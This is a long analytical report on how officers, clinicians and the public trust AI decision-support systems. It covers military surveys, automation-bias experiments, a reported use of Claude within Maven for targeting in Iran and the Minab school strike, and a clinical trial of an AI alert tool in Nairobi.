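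An effect of 0.11 is a little under half a point on the original five-point scale. Precision is close to what Perry means by accuracy, and regulation and human control are close to accountability. Officers gave all three similar weight. Average trust was nearly the same under international rules (0.67) and American ones (0.66). The platform and the other country using the technology had no clear effect.

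Officers were also willing to trade one condition for another. One wrote that they would want precision above 95 per cent for a strike system with no human to hold accountable. Similarly, full autonomy lowered trust ratings more when the technology was for strikes.

However, transparency was not one of the nine features. The experiment supports Perry's view that officers care about more than accuracy, but it can't show whether they care about understanding how a system reached its answer. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, but an officer would not yet know about them when deciding whether to trust a plan. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, although the scenario describes a technology troops are already using in a war, and the earlier article presents the same survey as evidence about the battlefield. A language model that drafts plans is even further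 from the scenario in the survey.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. Their future commanders might therefore want to set minimum standards of accuracy themselves.

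In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko says that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they don't trust, because military leaders describe them as game-changing. A supplier could therefore point to wide adoption across headquarters without showing that the officers there trust its product.

An Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), did include transparency. In its two experiments, 2,015 military personnel used a replica of a real system that recommends targets, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*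 that more detailed information removed this difference. He adds that they found no evidence of automation bias, but that a single study should be interpreted cautiously.

These participants behaved more as Perry expects than Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers did. They held back when the system was opaque and came to treat it like a human source once it was more transparent. However, their willingness to approve a strike doesn't show that approving it was right.

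### What patients and the public prefer

Medicine has the most direct comparisons of the three conditions. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of 1,027 Danish adults. Each person made 12 choices among three imaginary hospital AI systems and could reject all three. The systems differed in six features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to people's choices.

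Whether the doctor or the system was responsible for the decision accounted for 46.8 per cent of the total weight. Explanation accounted for 27.3 per cent, testing for discrimination 14.8 per cent and performance only 6.6 per cent. The rest went to the type of decision and the severity of the disease.

The researchers also gave each version of a feature a score, and these can be added up to compare whole systems. A system that performs only as well as a doctor (−0.319) and offers no explanation (−0.836), but leaves a doctor responsible (1.900), has a total of 0.745. A system that performs significantly better than a doctor (0.267) and explains itself as well as one (1.106), but is itself responsible for the decision (−1.900), has a total of −0.527. If the two are otherwise the same, people would on average prefer the first, even though it performs worse and offers no explanation.

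The survey may understate how much patients care about accuracy. The weight of a feature depends on the range the survey offers, and Ploug and colleagues never offered a system that was worse than a doctor. They acknowledge that including one would probably have raised the weight of performance. The responsibility feature also combined two things, because a doctor who is responsible for a decision presumably both makes it and answers for it. Some respondents may have cared more about having a human decide than about whom they could blame.

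People who choose tools for their own work may have different priorities. Ploug and colleagues cite a study of industry experts choosing a system to support aircraft turbine maintenance. Performance had 61 per cent of the weight in that choice and explainability 20 per cent. A planning officer uses the tool directly, as these experts do, but the soldiers who have to cross the river are more like patients, because they bear the consequences of a decision they did not make.

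Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when people can't have both accuracy and interpretability in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Their seven studies involved 2,475 people in the US and UK. In one, 261 Americans rated how important it was that AI systems with accuracies between 60 and 90 per cent could explain their decisions in ordinary language. The average rating was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level of accuracy.

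Two other studies, with 112 and 1,344 participants, used a slider instead of ratings. One end represented an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable, and the other an AI that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The average answer in both studies was on the accuracy side, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many answers probably fell on the explainability side.

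When the stakes were high, such as when an AI was allocating vaccines against a dangerous disease, people thought explanations more important but were also more willing to give them up for accuracy. The second effect was very small in the larger study. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

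The Danish and Anglo-American results may differ because the surveys covered different ranges of accuracy. The Danes chose among systems that were all at least as good as a doctor, while the slider in the Anglo-American survey ran down to a useless system. Both results would make sense if people first want a system to be accurate enough, and then care more about explanation and responsibility than about further gains in accuracy. That would be a reason to prefer minimum scores to a weighted average. However, neither survey directly tested whether people's priorities shift in this way, and preferences vary with the subject. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making*, which draws on citizens' juries, the public may value explanations less in healthcare than elsewhere, and less than professionals often assume.

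### When transparency costs accuracy

An army doesn't always have to choose between accuracy and transparency. Links to sources or a record of the model version need not make a plan less accurate, but some other kinds of transparency do.

Like Young's study, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested whether language models mention the hints that influence their answers. In an experiment with 660 responses, telling the models to disclose such influences nearly eliminated hidden ones. It also reduced accuracy from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent and increased how often the models followed the hints from 29.5 to 53.2 per cent. Perhaps the instruction drew the models' attention to the hints. If so, other ways of getting models to disclose influences would not necessarily reduce accuracy, but an army should still measure accuracy again after adding such an instruction.

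A disclosure that lowers a model's accuracy can still make a team safer, but only if people check the model's recommendations often enough. Suppose staff catch 40 per cent of the errors in the recommendations they check, and a disclosure would raise that share but lower accuracy from 95 to 93 per cent. The model would then make 70 errors per 1,000 recommendations instead of 50. If staff check 30 per cent of recommendations, 44 errors get through without the disclosure, and 49 would get through with it even if they caught every error they checked. If they check 90 per cent, the less accurate but more transparent model is safer once the disclosure raises the share of errors they catch above about 60 per cent.

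### Preferences and behaviour under pressure

Surveys like Lushenko's and Ploug's are good evidence of what people would accept or object to. This matters when an army decides what to buy, because staff may resist or quietly ignore a tool they dislike. The surveys are much weaker evidence of what people will do when they have ten minutes to judge a plan. Lushenko notes that his survey did not reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep.

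Kahn and colleagues measured both attitudes and behaviour. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. They gave an answer, received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could then change it. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

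In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages are out of all trials in those rounds, including ones in which the AI was right. The estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when only trials with wrong advice are counted and differences between the groups are adjusted for. Both are far below the rates at which Shaw and Nave's participants followed a chatbot's wrong answers. One likely reason is that everyone here had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice and could see the aircraft's features on the screen. An officer could also commit to an answer first, by writing down a rough fuel estimate before opening the model's.

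Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same rate as the public, and interpret this as aversion to algorithms. The figure is probably too high, because it seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. This is suggested by the 516 trials it is based on, which is about the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice.

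More of the cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public leaned the other way. But after the researchers controlled for group, a person's stated beliefs about AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, trust in AI did predict this. A commander therefore shouldn't rely on a questionnaire to identify the officers who will check the AI's advice. The cadets' training may explain their better results, but so might the three years between the surveys, the difference in nationality, or the cadets' having volunteered to take part.

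The advice was also labelled as coming from a source that had been extensively tested or one that was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the tested source (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. In principle, disclosing a test record should have the effect seen in the cadets, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so they gained nothing by heeding it. An army that wants officers to heed such labels has to make sure they are true.

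People can also disregard a system almost entirely. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each and asked them to decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips carried labels that looked like the output of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels detectably changed the decisions, though with only 81 participants the study could have missed a small effect. The researchers suggest that participants were confident in what they could see for themselves. An officer reading a forecast of enemy movement can't see the answer directly, and would probably depend on the system more.

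### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have varied accuracy, transparency and accountability together while people worked with a language model. The closest experiments varied only some of these. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that varied the type of explanation, whether the AI was right, and how certain it was. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, under a time limit, so the experiment measured both their decision to check and their final judgement. It did not vary whether anyone was accountable for the result. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) varied how helpful an adviser was and whether it was a person or a language model. Its 263 participants learned the right answer after each trial. It did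 not vary explanations or accountability.

An army could run the missing experiment with four groups of planners. The first would see only the model's plans, the second would also get sources, the third would have to justify its decisions to a reviewer but get no sources, and the fourth would get sources and have to justify its decisions. Software could record which plans people examined, so that researchers could estimate c and d separately. If the figures in the first table were right, the groups would catch 12, 24, 36 and 72 per cent of the bad plans, respectively. The army would need about 100 independent judgements of bad plans in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that sources and accountability together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects.

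Accurate models are difficult to study because their errors are rare. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, the planners in each group would have to review about 2,000 plans to encounter 100 bad ones. Researchers usually avoid this by making the AI wrong much more often, as Shaw and Nave did, but that may keep people more alert than a good model would. To learn how a staff behaves with a good model, an army would have to plant a few known errors among the real recommendations in long exercises and continue until it had enough cases to analyse.

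## What has happened where lives depended on people working with language models?

Armed forces and clinics already use language models without the results of such an experiment. In 2026, US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, used one to help choose targets in Iran. A year earlier, clinicians in Nairobi used one to check their decisions while they saw patients. The clinics had a comparison group and counted errors, whereas much of the public information about the campaign comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

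### What the model did in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that brings intelligence from many sources into one display. Palantir had built Anthropic's model, Claude, into the system.

The campaign's best-known figure, 1,000, is the number of targets the military struck in the first 24 hours, according to the Washington Post's original report as summarised in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry instead write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in that time. The Post's sources said that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. They did not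 say how many suggestions people had rejected, and without that number outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers were choosing targets or just approving them.

Besides producing lists, Maven recommended weapons, considering stocks and past results against similar targets, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) attributes the ranking and the draft legal justifications to Claude itself. A fluent legal justification is harder for a reviewer to check than coordinates, which can be compared with a map, and it resembles the one-sided explanations that led people in experiments to accept right and wrong answers alike.

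Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using AI tools to sift through data in seconds. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) quotes his assurance that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all help approve a target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

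It is unclear how long reviewers spent on each target. The strikes covered a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, but staff had prepared many of the targets beforehand. For example, 20 reviewers each working 12 hours a day for two days would have had about 29 minutes per target, but nobody has published the real number of reviewers. The most specific account is a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that staff used to take hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, including assessing how they fitted the operation's objectives, but did much of that work in several minutes with Maven.

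### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian officials have given totals of 168 and 175, and there is no final count.

The school stood on land that was once part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in March, in *U.S. at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says*, that military investigators held the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target. The school was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016.

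In April, no public evidence showed that Maven had nominated the school. Gupta cites a former senior defence official who warned against assuming that it had, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. Bloomberg reported in September that, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review, staff had entered the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and the site had emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Maven therefore seems to have helped put the school on that day's list, although the mistake was already in the data.

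Claude's contribution, as distinct from that of the rest of Maven, is still unclear. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that any AI system independently decided to attack a school.

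A UN fact-finding mission judged the people involved more harshly, concluding that the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission also found that the Americans had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, a detail missing from the Pentagon officials' accounts. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

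### Many checks against the same old record

The people reviewing the target could have learned that it was a school. Satellite pictures showed new walls, separate entrances and a painted sports field, and the school had its own website. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

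Adding reviewers does little to catch this kind of error if they all consult the same record. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have an out-of-date classification. If three reviewers check each target against separate sources, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of noticing a bad entry, they will together miss about one of the 10. If all three check the database that contains the errors, they will miss all 10.

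An explanation from the model wouldn't have helped much either. The model could have faithfully cited the Defense Intelligence Agency's classification as its reason for recommending the site. That explanation would also have done well on Perry's proposed traceability score, since the claim had a source that supported it. But the reviewers needed to know how old the source was. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. An interface could display that age beside each target and hold back any target without a recent picture. However, a strict limit might have held back a large part of the target list in Syria in the mid-2010s, where some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

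The officials who described the Pentagon's review said that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They did not explain why people expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and two people familiar with its contracts said that the government was primarily responsible for data quality. These users seem to have trusted the software with a task that its supplier had not accepted. Their trust lacked what Lee and See call specificity, since staff may have gone from correctly believing that Maven was good at combining data to wrongly inferring that it also checked whether the data was current.

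Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had also cut civilian harm prevention teams by roughly 90 per cent, which left Central Command's team with one person instead of 10. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have been enough to raise doubts about the target. It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

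### What Minab leaves open

Albergotti's sources blame people rather than AI and think an internet search could have prevented the strike. A language model could have done that search in seconds if someone had set it up to. But Palantir did not add a feature that re-examines the underlying intelligence until after the strike, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg. Blaming people therefore leaves out a design decision, also made by people, about what the software would check.

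Militaries made this kind of mistake long before language models. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases meant to protect embassies still had the old address. The school in Minab might also have been on the target list without Maven. Blaming the deaths on the model, or on trust in it, would require knowing whether staff in a slower campaign would have looked at a new picture of the site. They would have had more time to look.

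The strike also doesn't show how accurate the system was. Kane and Chaudhry put the campaign's total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days. One known error in 13,000 would be a tiny error rate only if every other strike hit a proper target, and the UN mission disputes that as well. It attributes a deadly strike in the city of Lamerd to the United States, while Central Command denies having attacked the city.

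A strike that hits the intended building can also be a bad decision, since an accurate target list doesn't show whether striking everything on it will end the war. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the AI-supported systems largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argues there that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

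Witnesses at a September hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike is consistent with that warning, since several groups of people took part in the process and, in the published accounts, none of them stopped it.

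The public still doesn't know who will be held accountable for the school strike. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. Members of both houses of Congress have proposed provisions to force their release. Until the findings are public, other headquarters and allies that use Maven have to learn about its role in the strike from anonymous officials.

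### Pressure to use new models

The Pentagon was meanwhile encouraging nearly everyone who works for it to use language models. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini, to about three million military and civilian staff and contractors. Hegseth told personnel to make AI part of their daily work and called it a teammate, the word Perry warns against. The department counted more than a million users within about two months. That figure measures use, and people told to log in may do so without trusting the answers.

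A month later, a new rule required the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. There is a reasonable case for hurrying, because models improve quickly and a staff that waits a year for approval may be using one that makes more mistakes than its enemy's. But Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models hallucinated on 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but the wide range matters more here because it means that experience with one model or task may be a poor guide to the next.

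If eight suppliers each released four models a year, and each model needed the 149 error-free trials that the officer's threshold requires, testing them all would take 4,768 trials a year for a single task. For fuel estimates, an army might manage 149 trials in 30 days, or about five a day. It could not test target identification that quickly if confirming what a building contains takes weeks. It would have to limit new models to tasks it could test quickly, or keep an older model for the rest.

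Kane and Chaudhry predict that operators will learn to distrust and bypass models whose failure modes nobody has identified. They also warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates may make operators too deferential. Staff in the same headquarters could do both, following a new model closely until its first serious mistake and then abandoning it.

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on the military using Claude to control fully autonomous weapons or to carry out mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they had no plans for either banned use, but that a private company should not have a veto over military operations.

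On 27 February, the day before the war began, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, and the company challenged the designation in court. Central Command still used Claude when the war began. Responsible Statecraft, citing the Washington Post's sources, reported that the military would not phase out Claude until it had found a replacement.

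Each side's position matches one of Perry's two answers about responsibility. If a model's creators should answer for what it does, as he proposes, they have good reason to want a say in how people use it. If commanders can never hand over their responsibility, the Pentagon has a reason to object when a supplier restricts their choices. The dispute might have been easier to settle if the two sides had separated what the model could do reliably, which Anthropic knows more about, from which lawful operations to undertake, which is for the government to decide.

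Nobody appears to have measured how the dispute affected users' confidence in Claude. Gupta reports that Pentagon users resisted the phaseout and estimated that recertifying systems without Claude could take 12 to 18 months. They may have resisted because they trusted the model or because replacing it during a war would be slow and disruptive, but the estimate supports only the second explanation.

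The designation was also confusing for users. An officer could reasonably take "supply-chain risk" to mean that someone might have tampered with the model, yet the same department was using it to rank targets. The dispute was over permitted uses, and the label was no guide to whether the coordinates were right. The West Point cadets who identified aircraft paid attention to whether their adviser had been extensively tested. If the department attaches warnings to products for reasons unrelated to reliability, officers may learn to ignore the warnings.

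On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. This makes the armed forces less dependent on one company's terms, but a planner who has learned where Claude tends to go wrong may soon have to start again with a different model.

### Will airmen trust AI agents?

The Air Force faces a version of this problem with less time to decide. Tucker reported in September that its future plans depend on whether airmen will trust AI. At a conference that month, Michael Hiatt, the technology chief of Epirus, called trust crucial when an airman has seconds to respond to a mass of drones. Epirus sells weapons for stopping drones, so he has a commercial interest in that trust. Barrett reports that Hiatt expects people to approve the system's actions at first and eventually only to start it. People would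 then have to do any checking beforehand, in tests and in the rules for switching the system on.

In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot writes that pilots learn to treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, but an autonomous aircraft's agent may do something both unexpected and right. An operator who stops the agent at every surprise will lose some of its best decisions, while one who lets every surprise pass may allow a collision. The pilot wants a manual that rates risk by how hard a task is for the agent, expresses that risk as a probability, and accounts for how much attention the operator can spare.

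The manual would also have to specify what operators are responsible for as conditions change. Otherwise, the pilot argues, operators will have no reason to trust the systems or to accept responsibility for what the systems do. The pilot has supervised such an aircraft in flight, and the argument is close to Perry's claim about accountability. It is one pilot's opinion, though, and concerns aircraft rather than language models.

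### Alerts in Nairobi's clinics

The medical case comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Robert Korom, Sarah Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that Penda ran with OpenAI, covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the clinicians' decisions.

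The clinician examined the patient and entered notes, a diagnosis and a treatment as usual. At set points in the visit, the model read the record and returned a colour. Green meant the model had flagged nothing, yellow came with advice the clinician could choose to read, and red interrupted the clinician with a warning about a possible safety problem. The clinician had to look at a red alert but could reject it. For clinicians in the comparison group, the tool ran in the background and displayed nothing.

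Independent doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimated that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Those figures imply that the reviewers found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits without the tool and treatment errors in more than half.

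Clinicians generally acted on the alerts. In the main part of the study, about 20 per cent of visits with the tool ended with a red alert unresolved, compared with about 40 per cent in the comparison group, where clinicians never saw the alerts. Over time, the share of visits with the tool that triggered any red alert also fell, from about 45 to 35 per cent. Clinicians may have learned from earlier alerts, but they may also have learned to write notes that avoided alerts without changing the care they gave.

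Penda appointed colleagues to help clinicians use the tool, told clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved, and rewarded good use. Korom and colleagues think this effort was necessary for the results. It amounts to a mild form of process accountability. The study can't separate the effect of this effort from that of the model, because the comparison group had neither.

The benefit to patients is less certain. At follow-up, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewing doctors judged the care from the records alone, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make the care look better than it was. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result. Penda and the health organisation PATH have since set up a randomised trial that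 measures patients' health.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of two clinics in Nigeria by Jason Abaluck and colleagues, shows why the notes may mislead. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after a language model commented on it. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients and were very satisfied with the advice. Doctors who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. But doctors at the clinics, who examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests did not show that the workers were detecting significantly more disease. Penda's study had no comparable check by someone who had seen the patient.

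Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its mistakes. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. Half received correct advice from a language model on every case, while the others received advice with deliberate mistakes in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent. The doctors could ignore the advice, but they had no patient to examine, so they lacked one of the best ways to check it.

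### What people could check, and who answered

| | Targets in Iran | Penda's clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged first | Maven ranked and recommended targets before the later reviews | The clinician, before the model commented |
| What people could check | Intelligence records and satellite pictures, some of them years old | The patient in the room, test results and the clinician's own notes |
| Time available | Several minutes for much of the work on target lists, with a further review in the last day or two | The rest of the patient's visit |
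| What they learned afterwards | Damage from the strike, with little public information about mistakes | Unresolved warnings, and how some patients were doing |
| Who answered | Nobody publicly identified by October | The treating clinician, with the clinic monitoring responses to alerts |

Time alone doesn't explain the difference, since people also differ in how easily they can check the information. A visit to a clinic is short, but a clinician who doubts an alert about a child's fever can take the temperature again. Central Command's reviewers may have had a day or more in total, but a reviewer at its headquarters in Florida could not walk into the building in Minab, and needed a recent picture or a source outside the database. The officer at the river is somewhere in between, able to phone the depot about fuel but with no direct way to check the enemy's plans.

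The clinicians also knew that AI Consult was looking for mistakes in decisions they had already made, whereas some of Maven's users wrongly assumed that it was looking for mistakes. An army could copy Penda's order of work by having officers assess a target or draft a plan before asking a model to find faults in it. Palantir's new feature is a step in this direction, and the person who described it to Bloomberg said that it had already caught some anomalies.

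Such a tool creates a new risk that people will treat the absence of a warning as approval. Suppose 10 targets on a list have outdated classifications, and the staff would find five of them without help. The tool flags four. If the staff check the other six as carefully as before, they find three more and miss three. If they stop checking targets the tool has not flagged, they miss six, one more than they would have missed without the tool. The same could happen with Penda's green light, so a clinic or headquarters that installs a tool like this should regularly have someone examine a sample of the cases it did not flag.
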